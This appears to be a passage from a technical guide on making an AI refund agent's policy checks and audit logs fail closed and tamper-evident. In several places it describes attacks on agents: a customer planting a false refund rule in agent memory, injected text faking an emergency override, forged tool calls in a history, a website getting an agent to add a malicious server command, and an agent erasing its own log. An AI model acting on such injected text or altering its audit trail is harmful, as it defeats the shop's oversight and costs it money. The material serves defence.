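| Between the authorisation record and the payment | No | Authorisation only | Nothing |
| Between the payment and the outcome record | Yes | Authorisation only | Nothing |
| After the outcome record | Yes | Both records | One record |

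With a record only after the payment, the log is empty in each of the first three rows, even though the shop has paid in one of them, so nobody would know to check. With records both before and after the payment, the shop still can't tell from the log whether the crash came just before or just after the payment, but it has a list of the calls to check.

The two log writes also differ in what the service can do when they fail. If the authorisation record fails, the service refuses the refund and no money moves. If the outcome record fails, the refund has already happened, so the service can only raise an alarm and stop taking new requests.

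The shop should therefore label a refund "unknown" if it has an authorisation record but no outcome record. Staff might pay the customer twice if they assumed the refund had failed, or never pay her if they assumed it had succeeded. The same uncertainty arises when the log is working but the payment provider times out, since the provider may have made the refund before the connection dropped.

The authorisation record should include the idempotency key so that the shop can find out whether the refund went through. A recovery job queries the provider for a refund with that key. If there is one, the job writes the missing outcome record. If not, the job runs the policy check again and resends the refund with the same key. Even if the original request was only delayed, the provider pays only once, as long as it still has the key stored.

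Many tools have no such key. A recovery job might search the sent folder after a crash interrupts an email, but a person may have to check the files if the crash interrupts a script that edits them. Until somebody has determined whether a refund went through, the service should also refuse new refunds for the same order.

For large refunds, the service also has to mark the staff approval as used. If it does this first and the log then fails, staff have to approve the refund again. The shop can avoid this by keeping approvals and authorisation records in the same database and updating both in one transaction, so that either both changes take effect or neither does.

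Writing records in a sensible order is not enough if the code ignores a failed write. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) gives the procedure that its penetration-testing agent uses for each tool call. The procedure logs the request before checking it and logs a digest of the result afterwards, but has no step for a failed log write. As published, it also returns a refusal without logging it, so a refused request and a call that crashed halfway would look the same in the log. The shop's version avoids this by writing a separate record for each refusal.

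### The audit rule in Commey's broker

The broker in Zero-Trust Agent Cells follows the same order. It appends an authorisation record before an allowed operation and a final record with the result afterwards. It writes a decision record for requests that are refused or waiting for approval. If the broker can't write the authorisation record, it doesn't run the operation. If it can't write the final record, it reports an audit failure, which Commey acknowledges cannot undo the operation's effect.

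The broker also checks the existing log when it starts and refuses to add to a damaged one. This fits the rest of the design, but it can make an outage longer. The check covers about 44,000 records a second, so a log of ten million records would take nearly four minutes. If the log is damaged, the broker can't record authorisations, so agents have to wait until somebody repairs or replaces it.

When a program's write command returns, the data may not be on disk yet. The operating system usually holds new data in memory first, because writing in larger batches is faster. Data held there survives if the program crashes, but not if the power fails. To be sure of keeping it, the program has to sync, which means asking the operating system to put the data on disk and waiting until it has.

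Commey made syncing optional for audit records and turned it off for the measurements. Without syncing, a power cut just after an operation could destroy its authorisation record while the operation's effect remained. Signing and appending an audit record took 0.12 milliseconds. Syncing each one would probably add a few milliseconds, as it does for the broker's list of past requests. That delay would be unnoticeable when a shop pays refunds, but it might noticeably slow an agent that reads thousands of small files.

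### Precedents in other software

Designers of older systems have faced the same choice, and several of them let the operator stop the system when its log fails.

HashiCorp's Vault stores passwords and keys and gives them to programs that need them. An operator can enable audit devices, such as a file or a network connection, and Vault sends each one a record of every request and response. According to HashiCorp's *Audit devices*, Vault does not respond to a request if none of the enabled devices can record it. Only one device has to succeed, so HashiCorp strongly recommends enabling at least two.

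The second device helps when one device returns an error, because Vault carries on with the other. But if a device hangs, so that a write never finishes, Vault waits for it and every request hangs too, even if the other device works. HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* gives a network outage as an example. The shop's service should therefore put a time limit on each log write and treat a late one as failed.

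Vault can also fail when no audit device can log the response, an error listed in HashiCorp's *Recover from a blocked audit scenario while using local syslog socket*. By then Vault has presumably processed the request, so a caller that gets no answer can't assume the request had no effect.

Vault's protection doesn't cover a new installation until an administrator enables an audit device, or the few operations, including unlocking Vault after a restart, that never go through the audit system.

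**Kubernetes.** Kubernetes is a system for running programs across many machines, and its API server receives the commands that control them. Kubernetes' *Auditing* describes three ways for this server to write its log:

| Mode | Does the request wait for the log? | What happens if the log fails |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | No | The request continues, and the server may drop records |
| Blocking | Yes | The request continues |
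| Blocking-strict | Yes | The request fails if the server can't log its arrival |

Only the blocking-strict mode fails closed, and only if the server cannot write the record it makes when a request arrives. This matches the order derived above, since a later failure would come after the server had begun to act.

Blocking-strict mode stops a request only when the server fails to record its arrival. The first sample policy in the Kubernetes documentation tells the server not to make that record, presumably to keep the log short. If an administrator copied that policy and turned on blocking-strict, requests would still go through when the log failed, and nothing would reveal the problem before then.

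Batch mode, the default for sending records to a remote service, holds up to 10,000 records in memory and drops new ones when that buffer is full. On a server that handles 100 requests a second and records each twice, the buffer holds 50 seconds of records. Tracing libraries, which developers use to find slow or faulty code, typically also send records in the background and discard some under load, because developers would rather lose a few records than slow down the application. If a shop uses its tracing library as its audit log, it may lose the record of a refund on a busy afternoon without anyone seeing an error.

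The Linux audit system records events such as file access and has separate settings for several kinds of failure. An administrator can configure the machine to respond to a full log disk by ignoring it, sending a warning, deleting the oldest logs, stopping recording, restricting access to a single user at the console, or shutting down. The *auditd.conf* manual page, as copied on man.cx, recommends the last two for environments that follow a strict government security profile, which requires the system to deny access if it can't create an audit trail.

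Another setting covers failures inside the kernel, such as a queue of audit records that grows too long. By default, the kernel prints a message and carries on. Administrators can instead set it to panic, which stops the whole machine. *auditctl(8)* suggests that secure environments will probably want this.

The US standards agency NIST publishes a catalogue called *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Its control AU-5 requires an organisation to alert named people when audit logging fails and to choose what else to do. Options include shutting down, overwriting the oldest records, and doing nothing beyond the alert.

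A stricter addition, AU-5(4), requires a full or partial shutdown or a mode with fewer functions when logging fails, unless another way of logging is available. According to CSF Tools' *AU-5*, NIST's standard control sets for low-impact and moderate-impact systems include only the basic control. A shop that follows one of those sets can therefore keep paying refunds through a log failure and still comply.

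Published advice on the Linux settings also differs. Tenable's *4.1.2.3 Ensure system is disabled when audit logs are full* puts detecting unauthorised access ahead of availability where security needs are high. ATO Pathways recommends single-user mode when the disk is full, but accepts that some systems need availability more than a record of every action.

These precedents show that stopping when logging fails is an established practice, though often an optional one. They mostly concern whole machines or central services, where stopping affects everyone. The shop can stop just one tool, which disrupts much less.

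### When the policy service or another part fails

A missing policy decision needs the same treatment as a missing record. The table gives a workable response for the shop in each case:

| What fails | Response | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| The policy file is unreadable at start-up | Do not start | Starting with an empty policy that the engine treats as "no restrictions" |
| A new policy file is unreadable while the service runs | Refuse refunds until staff supply a valid file | Continuing for days on old rules that allow an account the new file removed |
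| The policy service is unreachable | Refuse | Reusing an approval from an earlier call |
| The policy service is slow | Refuse after a fixed time, such as two seconds | Paying when an "allow" arrives after the refusal |
| The approval store is down | Refuse refunds that need approval, but continue with small ones | Accepting the agent's claim that staff approved |
| The policy does not name the tool | Refuse | Guessing which known tool the model meant |

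The second row is debatable. A shop might reasonably keep the old rules for a few minutes while someone fixes a typo, since those rules were good enough an hour ago. But if staff were changing the file to block a thief's account, the thief could keep using it during those minutes. Checking that a new file loads before installing it prevents most of these failures.

The code that reads the policy service's answer also needs care. It should continue only if it receives a well-formed "allow" for the call in question:

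```python
if reply.get("decision") != "deny": run(call)     # an error message passes
if reply.get("decision") == "allow" and reply.get("call_id") == call.id:
    run(call)                                     # an error message fails
```

The first line repeats the mistake that let NaN through ScopeGate's money check.

AegisAgent's *Fail-closed behavior guide* sets out fail-closed rules for a gateway that authorises agents' tool calls. The gateway does not start if it can't parse its policy file, and it denies any action that no policy permits. If the agent's program can't reach the gateway, or gets any reply other than a successful one, AegisAgent's client library denies the call itself, so the tool's code never runs. The library does this in a wrapper inside the agent's own program, so calling the tool directly would bypass it.

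The error returned to the agent should make clear that the failure is temporary. If the error reports only that the service refused the call, the model may try different arguments or another tool, even though nothing it sends can succeed. A message that refunds are temporarily unavailable lets the agent tell the customer to expect a delay. The runtime should wait longer before each successive retry, because hundreds of conversations retrying every second could prevent the policy service from recovering.

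### The cost in availability

The obvious objection is that each required service adds another way for the agent to stop. Suppose the policy service and the log are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently. Refunds work only when both do, and a year has 8,760 hours:

```
both working:   0.999 × 0.999       = 0.998001
hours stopped:  8,760 × (1 − 0.998001) ≈ 17.5 a year
```

If the shop adds another log destination and needs only one of the two to accept each record, logging fails only when both are down. That happens 0.001 × 0.001 of the time, or one part in a million. The policy service then causes nearly all the remaining downtime:

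| Arrangement, with each part available 99.9% of the time | Hours stopped a year |
|---|---|
| One policy service and one log | 17.5 |
| One policy service and two logs, either sufficient | 8.8 |
| The same, but a tenth of each log's downtime affects both | 9.6 |
| One policy service and two logs, where a fault in either stops everything | 26.3 |
| Two policy services and two logs, one of each sufficient | 0.02 (about a minute) |

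The fourth row shows the outcome for a system like Vault if every log fault were a hang. Adding a second log would then make the agent less available.

The last row is too optimistic, because two services rarely fail independently. Two log servers may share a power supply, a network connection or an expired certificate, and a bad software update can take down both at the same time. Noumi and colleagues use the same formula for model providers. An outage of 18 days a year leaves one provider available about 95.1% of the time. With a second such provider, at least one would be available roughly 99.76% of the time. They call the assumption of independence optimistic, since one regulatory action could affect several providers at once.

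The shop itself loses little. If it pays 20 refunds an hour, 17.5 hours of downtime delays about 350 refunds a year, and customers get their money once the service returns. A single long outage just after Christmas would do more harm than the same hours spread across the year. If the service failed open instead, about 175 refunds a year would go out without a policy check and another 175 or so without a log. An attacker who can cause an outage could obtain more refunds than that, and larger ones.

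The 99.9% figure is an assumption for the arithmetic. A small shop that runs its log on one old server may do much worse, and it should measure its own outages before deciding how many copies it needs.

### Flooding the log

If refunds stop whenever the audit log fails, an attacker can stop them by filling the log's disk. The attacker doesn't need any permissions, because refused requests are logged too. At one kilobyte per record, a thousand refused requests a second would fill a 100-gigabyte disk in a little over a day.

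Deleting the oldest records to make room is a poor choice here, even though it would let refunds continue and both Linux and NIST list it as an option. An attacker could steal money and then send enough junk to push the records of the theft out of the log.

Limiting the requests is safer. Another of NIST's additions, AU-5(3), has a system reject or delay network traffic that would exceed its capacity to log. The shop can cap the number of requests per customer before they reach the policy check, and write one record per batch of rejected requests. It can also set aside space for authorisation records, so that a flood of refusals can't use up the space needed to record real refunds.

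The log should have its own disk partition, as the manual page for the Linux audit system suggests, so that no other program can fill it. The audit system can send a warning when free space falls below a chosen level. The shop should set that level high enough to give staff time to move old records elsewhere.

A response as severe as the Linux panic setting can help an attacker. A long queue of audit records can trigger a panic, so anyone who can generate events fast enough may be able to stop the whole machine. Under the shop's design, a successful flood of events stops refunds but leaves the website running.

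### Keeping some work going

When the shop's central log is unreachable, the refund service can keep working by writing records to its own disk, syncing them and forwarding them later. This is known as spooling. The local write still has to succeed before the service pays a refund. NIST describes a similar arrangement, in which a system holds its logs only until it can transfer them to another system.

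A spool only delays the point at which the service must refuse refunds. Twenty refunds an hour produce so little data that the disk could hold years of records, so the shop should set a time limit instead. It might stop refunds if the service has been unable to forward a record for two hours. Until the service forwards a record, the only copy is on the machine that makes the payments, and anyone who takes over that machine could change it. The agent must have no access to the spool.

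**Low-risk reads.** The shop may prefer to let some calls run without a log because they do so little harm. AegisAgent takes this approach only when the in-memory queue that feeds its security alerts is full. The gateway then denies calls that change something or carry high risk, but continues to evaluate low-risk reads. If the gateway is unreachable, or its database can't store the audit record, every call fails, including reads.

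AegisAgent's developers state that they have a test for every row of their failure table, but the tests they list do not include one for a full queue or a failed audit write. Nobody outside the project appears to have checked that AegisAgent behaves as the table describes.

The difficult part is deciding which reads are low-risk. The support agent could safely look up opening hours or the price of a kettle during an outage. Reading customers' orders changes nothing either, but an agent under an attacker's influence could read thousands of them and email them out, and the shop would have no record of whose data it had lost. The shop should list the low-risk reads in the policy in advance, rather than let the model judge during the outage how risky a call is.

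| Call | Central log down, spool working | Log and spool both down | Policy service down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up opening hours | Run | Run | Run, if a fixed local list permits it |
| Read a customer's order | Run | Refuse | Refuse |
| Refund up to 100 pounds | Run for up to two hours | Refuse | Refuse |
| Refund between 100 and 500 pounds | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The last row is stricter than necessary. The shop could safely record an approved refund of 240 pounds in the spool, but it loses little by making the few large refunds wait.

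**Emergency override.** Someone will eventually want to turn the requirement off to get refunds moving. dc-tec's *Audit request and response failures*, a guide for operators of the secrets manager OpenBao, tells them to get security approval before disabling, replacing or moving an audit device, and not to disable every device just to clear an alert.

An override is a bypass that the shop builds on purpose, so it needs its own limits. A sensible one would require two members of staff, cover only refunds up to 100 pounds and end automatically after an hour. Its use should leave a record somewhere that doesn't depend on the broken log, even if only on a signed sheet of paper. The agent must not be able to request it or turn it on, since an attacker could use injected text to fake an emergency. Afterwards, staff should compare the provider's list of payments with the orders and add the missing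 records, marked as late entries.

An override for the policy check is harder to justify than one for the log, because the ceiling and the verified list still apply when the log fails. Without the policy check, staff would have to approve each refund by hand, and they could more easily issue the refunds themselves through the provider's website.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Refusing to act when the audit log fails may only annoy a customer whose refund is late, but it can also block an action that would prevent injury. For example, an agent that manages a heating plant may need to close a leaking gas valve while its log is down. The system should allow that call even if a full disk has stopped the log.

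NIST's control SC-24 requires a system to fail into a known state. According to Open Security Architecture's *SC-24 Fail in Known State*, a known safe state helps prevent failures that injure people or destroy property. If an agent controls a valve that is safe when closed, a policy check that denies every request when it fails could block the command to close the valve and leave it open.

The plant's engineers can resolve this by deciding in advance which single action is safe and allowing it without the policy service or the central log:

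```python
if call.name == "set_valve" and call.arguments == {"position": "closed"}:
    try_local_record(call)        # a failure here does not stop the action
    valve.close()
else:
    authorise_record_and_run(call)
```

Opening the valve still needs every check. An attacker who breaks the log can close the valve, which may leave a building cold, but can't release gas. Ideally, the emergency shutoff doesn't depend on the agent. A simple controller wired to a gas sensor can close the valve even if the model, the network and the runtime have all failed.

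Closing the valve could also hurt people if it feeds a hospital's only boiler in January, so the engineers may decide that the agent should leave the valve alone and call a person. They have to decide this for each device, because neither "allow" nor "refuse" is safe for all of them.

A milder version of the problem occurs when a failure interrupts a job with several steps. Suppose a customer whose coffee machine broke asks for a refund instead of the replacement she has on order. The agent cancels the replacement, the log then fails, and the service blocks the refund, leaving her with neither a working machine nor her money. The agent could check that refunds are available before it cancels anything, though the log might still fail a moment later. It would be better to issue the refund before cancelling the order, so that an interruption leaves the shop with a spare order that staff can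 cancel the next morning.

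## Keeping the audit log complete and detecting tampering

The refund service blocks a payment when a write to its audit log returns an error. Sometimes a write appears to succeed but the record is missing or unreadable, and then the service does not block the payment.

### Records that disappear without an error

Jing found this fault in the Windows system described earlier. When the benchmark ran its cases one after another, the log contained every expected entry. Jing then had several programs write to the log at once:

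| Programs writing at once | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

The test also left 12 torn lines, which are fragments of records. Losses like these can happen when two programs both look up where the file ends and then write at the same position, so one record overwrites the other and neither program gets an error. A shop that pays 20 refunds an hour would lose far fewer records because its programs would rarely write at the same moment, but the fault would also be harder to notice.

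Jing fixed it by using a lock that lets only one program write at a time, writing each record in a single operation, and syncing each record to disk. No records were missing in five repetitions with up to eight programs, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. A file lock suits programs that share one machine. If the shop's programs run on several machines, they should send their records to a single log service that does all the writing.

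Unreadable records are easy to overlook too. Programs that read logs often skip any line they can't parse, so that one bad line doesn't stop a whole report:

```python
for line in log:
    try:
        records.append(parse(line))
    except ParseError:
        damaged += 1      # without this count, nobody learns of the bad line
```

Jing recommends a separate health check that counts torn lines. If a torn line was an authorisation record, the shop's recovery job never checks whether the refund it authorised went through. The shop should therefore raise an alarm if the count is above zero.

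### Gaps in deployed assistants

According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, a security researcher found in July 2025 that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, could read a company's file without the audit log recording the access. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it that August but did not inform customers, as heise online's *AI assistant* also reported. Customers' earlier logs may therefore be incomplete. Tony Redmond (2025) confirmed in *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* that the records contained file details again. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) lists no specific harm.

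A log can also omit changes to the agent itself. In *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, Knowles (2026) tested Microsoft's tool for building agents by changing an agent's settings, waiting 24 hours and searching the log. Four kinds of event that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged were missing: changing an agent's login requirement, changing its conversation logging, sharing it with other users and publishing a new version. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users, turned off its conversation log and published the result without any of those steps being logged.

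Microsoft fixed all four by October 2025. When Knowles tested again, the events for login and conversation logging appeared only some of the time, and Microsoft's engineers could not reproduce the problem. The shop needs similar records of its own, because a change to the refund policy or the verified list can cost more than any single refund.

Audit logs sometimes leave out a whole product. CodeNote's *How to Get Audit Logs on Claude Team Plan* describes a period when Anthropic excluded Cowork, its desktop agent, from audit logs. Customers could collect monitoring data from Cowork, but Anthropic called that data "not a replacement for audit logs". Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces session records for both products, with prompts, tool calls and verified user IDs. This coverage is in beta and leaves out Claude Code on the web and sessions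 run through other companies' clouds. A company whose staff use both the desktop and web versions would have records of only some of their work.

### What each record should contain

Suppose the shop discovers in March that a refund it paid in January was wrong. These fields, mostly drawn from lists by Surapani and colleagues and by Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, would let staff work out what happened with the coffee machine:

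| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Who asked, and on whose behalf | The support agent, for the customer logged in as the owner of C-1042 |
| Task | Message M-881, about a broken coffee machine |
| Tool and arguments | `issue_refund`, 24,000 pence, C-1042 |
| Policy decision | Held for approval under rule 4 of policy version 17 |
| Approval | Staff member 12 at 14:05, with a digest of the screen shown |
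| Software | Versions of the agent and the tool |
| Result | Paid, with the payment provider's reference |

The result goes in the outcome record, and everything else goes in the authorisation record. The policy version matters because the rules may change over time.

The top row is often the weak point. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in every environment. An agent uses the same key for every customer, so a record that identifies only the key would not distinguish a legitimate refund from a fraudulent one.

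Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of the log because it varies between models, it raises privacy concerns, and model providers may forbid logging it. The reasoning is also weak evidence. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) have the code around the model write every record, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

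Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the one relevant policy decision. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, while a search by field returned only that decision. They wrote both the incident and the queries, so the difference may be smaller in real investigations.

Searches can slow down as the log grows. Jing's system looks up approvals in its log, and finding a recent one among 50,000 lines took 164 milliseconds. Reading backwards from the end of the file cut that to less than one millisecond, but finding the oldest record still took 228 milliseconds.

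Article 12 of the EU's AI Act covers automatic logging for high-risk AI systems, which probably don't include a refund agent. Surapani and colleagues note that the Act requires traceability but does not prescribe a design.

### Secrets and personal data

A log with every customer's bank details and complaints would be worth stealing. The service should remove passwords and keys before it writes a record, because removing them later means altering the log. A record can identify a payment key by name without containing the key itself.

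Replacing a bank account number with an ordinary hash gives little protection, because an eight-digit number has only 100 million possible values and a thief can hash each one and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest a keyed hash for identifiers. Nobody can compute it without the secret key, and the same account always produces the same value, so staff can still find every refund sent to it.

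Investigators sometimes need the full text, so Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt it and store it separately, keeping only its digest in the log. Each event has its own encryption key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. However, the system derives the event keys from a master key for each batch, and anyone who obtains that master key can read the whole batch.

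This arrangement also lets the shop erase a customer's data without altering the log, because encrypted text is unreadable without its key. The shop would have to re-encrypt anything in the batch that it wants to keep and then destroy the batch's key, because that key can regenerate the key for any single event. A random key for each customer would be simpler to delete, but the shop would have to store all those keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that deleting keys satisfies European data-protection law.

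### Linking the records in a chain

A hash chain makes alterations detectable by putting a digest of each record, also called its hash, into the next one. If H is the hash function, the rule is:

```
prev(i) = H(record i−1)
```

Here are three records from the shop, with hashes shortened to four characters:

```
record 1   prev 0000   authorised: 6,000 pence to C-1042   hash a41f
record 2   prev a41f   outcome: paid                       hash 7c02
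record 3   prev 7c02   authorised: 9,000 pence to C-2210   hash e95b
```

If a thief changes 6,000 to 600 in record 1, the record's hash changes to something like 13d8. Record 2 still contains the original hash, a41f, so a program that checks the chain finds a mismatch. Deleting record 2 also causes a mismatch, because record 3 contains 7c02 but now follows record 1, whose hash is a41f.

The thief can delete record 3 without causing a mismatch, since records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues tried an edit and a deletion at each of ten positions in a log of 10,000 records. The chain alone revealed all of them except the edit and the deletion at the very end.

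Those figures are for a careless attacker. Someone who can rewrite the file can change record 1, put its new hash into record 2, and continue through the last record so that every link matches. Signing each record with a key the attacker doesn't have prevents this, but doesn't reveal whether the latest records have been deleted.

To detect either attack, the shop needs a copy of the latest hash somewhere the thief can't change it. If another machine has stored e95b as the hash of record 3, a log that ends at record 2 or has a different hash at record 3 fails the check. Records written since the last copy remain unprotected. With 20 refunds an hour and two records for each, an hourly copy leaves up to 40 records unprotected.

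To close that gap, the log service can return a signed receipt with the record's number and hash each time it stores a record, and the refund service can send the receipt to a separate store. If the log later ends at record 2, a receipt for record 3 proves that somebody deleted that record. The shop could also put the authorisation record's hash in the payment's reference field, if the payment provider has one. The provider's statement would then contain a hash for every refund, and a thief in the shop's systems couldn't edit the statement.

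A chain also needs its records in a single order. If two programs each add a record after record 3, the chain splits. Bindschaedler and colleagues send all records through one writer, which also avoids the collisions that Jing measured.

### Actions that never reached the log

A valid chain does not prove that the service recorded every action. If the service never writes a record for an action, the next record links to the previous one and the chain shows no gap. If Microsoft had chained and signed every record in Copilot's audit log, the file accesses would still have been missing. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their system.

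Numbering can reveal some of these omissions. If the refund service gives each request the next number before it writes anything, a lost record leaves a gap in the sequence. Numbering doesn't reveal payments that someone makes with a stray key, because those requests never get a number. To find them, the shop has to compare its log with the provider's list of payments.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove which version of the software is running, so that an outsider could check that nobody had disabled the logging. They have not built this, and it would not reveal tool calls that bypassed the gateway.

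### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can write to its own log can erase the evidence of what it did. The unconfined agent in Commey's tests could do this. Jing's design keeps the policy, the policy check and the log outside the area where the agent can write.

The shop can also run the log service on a separate machine with a different administrator. The log service accepts new records from the refund service and has no command to change or delete old ones. An attacker who takes over the refund service could then add false records but couldn't alter earlier ones. Staff should distrust everything the refund service wrote after the takeover, even if the chain is valid.

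The agent still influences the records' contents because it supplies some of the arguments. In a plain-text log, a complaint could include a line break followed by a line that looks like a staff approval. Encoding each record as JSON prevents this, as it did for Vercel's signatures.

The same caution applies to labels that identify the source of information. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which a check relied on a statement of origin inside a tool's output. One planted line in that output defeated the check on most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The remedy was to use the runtime's own records to match each output to the call that produced it.

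### Where to store the latest hash

The right place depends on who might dispute the log. An outside party may suspect the shop itself of changing records, and a copy on another of the shop's machines won't settle that. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several options, including anchoring, which means publishing a hash where nobody can later change it:

| Method | What an outsider has to trust | Where it fits |
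|---|---|---|
| Log signed by the shop | The shop and its signing key | Routine checks |
| Write-once storage | The storage and whoever runs it | Internal audits |
| Timestamping authority or public transparency log | The organisation that runs it | Parties that agreed on it in advance |
| Public blockchain | That the blockchain keeps running | Parties with no agreed intermediary |

Their own system, Agent Flight Recorder, uses a blockchain. It collects records in batches of, for example, 100. It hashes the records in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one remains, called the Merkle root. To prove that a record was in the batch, the shop needs to supply only that record and seven other hashes. The system combines each batch's Merkle root, M, with the previously published value:

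```
R(t) = H(M(t) followed by R(t−1))
```

It publishes R(t), which is 32 bytes long and contains no customer data. A missing batch then breaks the sequence of published values.

Publication also exposes an operator that shows one version of its log to its auditor and another to a customer, even though both chains would be valid. In tests at ten positions, only the configuration with published values detected this, and it did so every time.

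Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing the values for 100,000 records in batches of 100 would cost 2.30 dollars on a low-fee network built on top of Ethereum, or 6,885 dollars on Ethereum itself. At 40 records an hour, the shop would take two and a half hours to fill a batch, which gives a thief plenty of time. Publishing every ten minutes instead would cost about 120 dollars a year at the low-fee network's rates.

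The shop probably doesn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and they did not test their system against the cheaper alternatives. A published hash can't restore a lost record. An operator could also delay publishing a hash while altering recent records, so somebody has to watch for late hashes.

### Recording changes to memory and context

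A complete log of tool calls may not show why the agent made a call. Suppose a customer writes on Monday that head office allows goodwill refunds of 90 pounds without questions, and the agent saves a note of this in its memory. On Thursday, in another conversation, the agent retrieves the note and requests a 90-pound refund for a customer who is due nothing. The policy allows the refund, and nothing in the log connects the refund to Monday's message.

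Shah and Kathrotia would log each step in between. Their system writes a record when the agent reads something, loads material into its prompt, summarises an old conversation, saves or merges memories, calls a tool, returns to an earlier state or passes work to another agent. Each record identifies the step's inputs and outputs, with labels for how far to trust them. Staff could trace Thursday's refund to the note and then to Monday's message.

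They tested this on 120 normal runs and 120 runs with planted faults:

| What the log covers | Faults detected | False alarms | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| OpenTelemetry, a standard tracing format | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| All steps, checked by code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| All steps, with some checks by a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Most of the faults Shah and Kathrotia chose involved memory, summaries or restored state, so a log of tool calls was bound to do badly. The figures are better evidence that such faults leave few traces in ordinary logs than of how often the faults occur. The design also assumes the attacker can't modify the runtime, and it doesn't protect against an operator who rewrites the log.

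The records take up little space, about half a megabyte per thousand steps. The material they refer to can take up more, and keeping it conflicts with deleting personal data. Shah and Kathrotia require the shop to keep any part of a conversation that contributed to a memory until that memory is deleted. If Monday's customer asks the shop to erase her messages, the shop also has to find and delete the note that the agent made from them.

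## What agent frameworks and protocols leave switched off by default

The shop has had to build its own policy check, refund service, approval store and audit log. A small business that installs an agent framework in a hurry won't build any of these. It will run its agent with the framework's default settings, so its safety depends mostly on what the framework's makers chose.

### What public agencies ask of software makers

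In 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from several other countries published a guide for software makers, *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*. CISA defines a product as secure by default if it is secure to use "out of the box" with little or no configuration and its security features cost nothing extra. The purpose is to move the work of staying secure from customers to makers, because customers misconfigure products and install patches late.

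Many products come with a hardening guide, which lists the settings a customer should change to make them safe. The agencies want makers to shorten these guides and add alerts that people will notice. Inside Cybersecurity reports that the agencies' publication also compares hardening guides with loosening guides. A loosening guide starts from the safe configuration and explains the risk of relaxing each setting. The difference matters most for customers who read neither, because a product that relies on a hardening guide leaves them exposed.

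For the shop's framework, this means the policy check should run even if the developer does nothing, and a colleague reading the code should be able to tell if someone has turned it off. None of the three frameworks that Mellafe Zuvic audited runs such a check by default. Their makers aren't required to change this, because the agencies only urge them to follow the guide.

### Documented risks in Strands and Vercel's kit

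AWS fixed the flaw in its managed AgentCore harness that let callers supply their own tool calls. The open-source Strands code for Python still runs a tool call in the latest message without calling the model. A proposal from April 2026 would have removed this shortcut, but the project closed it unmerged on 19 June. The Hacker News found the shortcut still there on 5 August. AWS told the researchers that customers are responsible for this behaviour under its shared-responsibility model, and added a warning to the documentation.

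AWS reasonably argues that Strands can't determine where an application's messages come from, and that a developer who builds the history from the application's own records is safe. However, the code just above the shortcut is narrower and restores only a tool call that the agent itself stored before an interruption. That probably covers the main legitimate use. Some applications may depend on the shortcut, but it is hard to see why it should be on for everyone else.

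The Strands Agents documentation includes a function that strips tool calls from the end of an untrusted history. It has to repeat until the last message contains none because, according to the documentation, deleting a message containing only a tool call can leave another tool call at the end. A developer who writes a simpler version may well miss this. Strands could run this function by default and let developers turn it off. Forged tool results would still reach the model, so the function does not replace a trusted history.

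A safety feature can also be switched on but cover less than its name suggests. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails filters what goes into and comes out of a model. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* explains that this protection doesn't cover the data an agent exchanges with its tools, and describes three checkpoints developers can add to protect that data. A shop that has turned guardrails on could easily assume they already check refunds.

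Vercel's fix for forged approvals rechecks a call's arguments in every application that upgrades, but its signatures are off until a developer turns them on. They are off by default because signing needs a secret, and a secret included in a public package would be the same for everyone. The kit could instead refuse to run approved calls until the developer supplies a secret. That would break existing applications that use approvals without signing, so a new major version would be the natural time to make the change.

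### The dispute over starting local servers

Many MCP servers are small programs on the user's own machine. The client starts the server with a command and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, an arrangement called stdio. In MCP's development kit for Python, the command can come from the developer or from somebody else:

```python
StdioServerParameters(command="python", args=["orders_server.py"])
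StdioServerParameters(command=form["command"], args=form["args"])
```

The first line always starts the shop's order server. The second runs whatever somebody typed into a form, including a command that deletes every file. The kit treats both lines the same way. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the developer gets an error only after the command has run.

In April 2026 the security company OX Security published *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, which calls this a critical flaw in the design of MCP. OX Security ran commands on six live platforms that exposed the setting. On one of them, Letta AI, the web page offered only remote servers, but Letta's backend also accepted a stdio command if a logged-in user altered the request. The coding tool Windsurf let its agent edit the file that lists local servers, so a malicious website could get the agent to add an entry, which Windsurf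 then ran without a click from the user.

OX Security also cites 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The download count is a poor measure of exposure because it includes applications that only ever use a fixed command, like the first line above. The company sells tools that detect unsafe stdio settings, so it gains from alarm about them. The demonstrations are much better evidence, and three of the ten products in the company's table had patches when it published.

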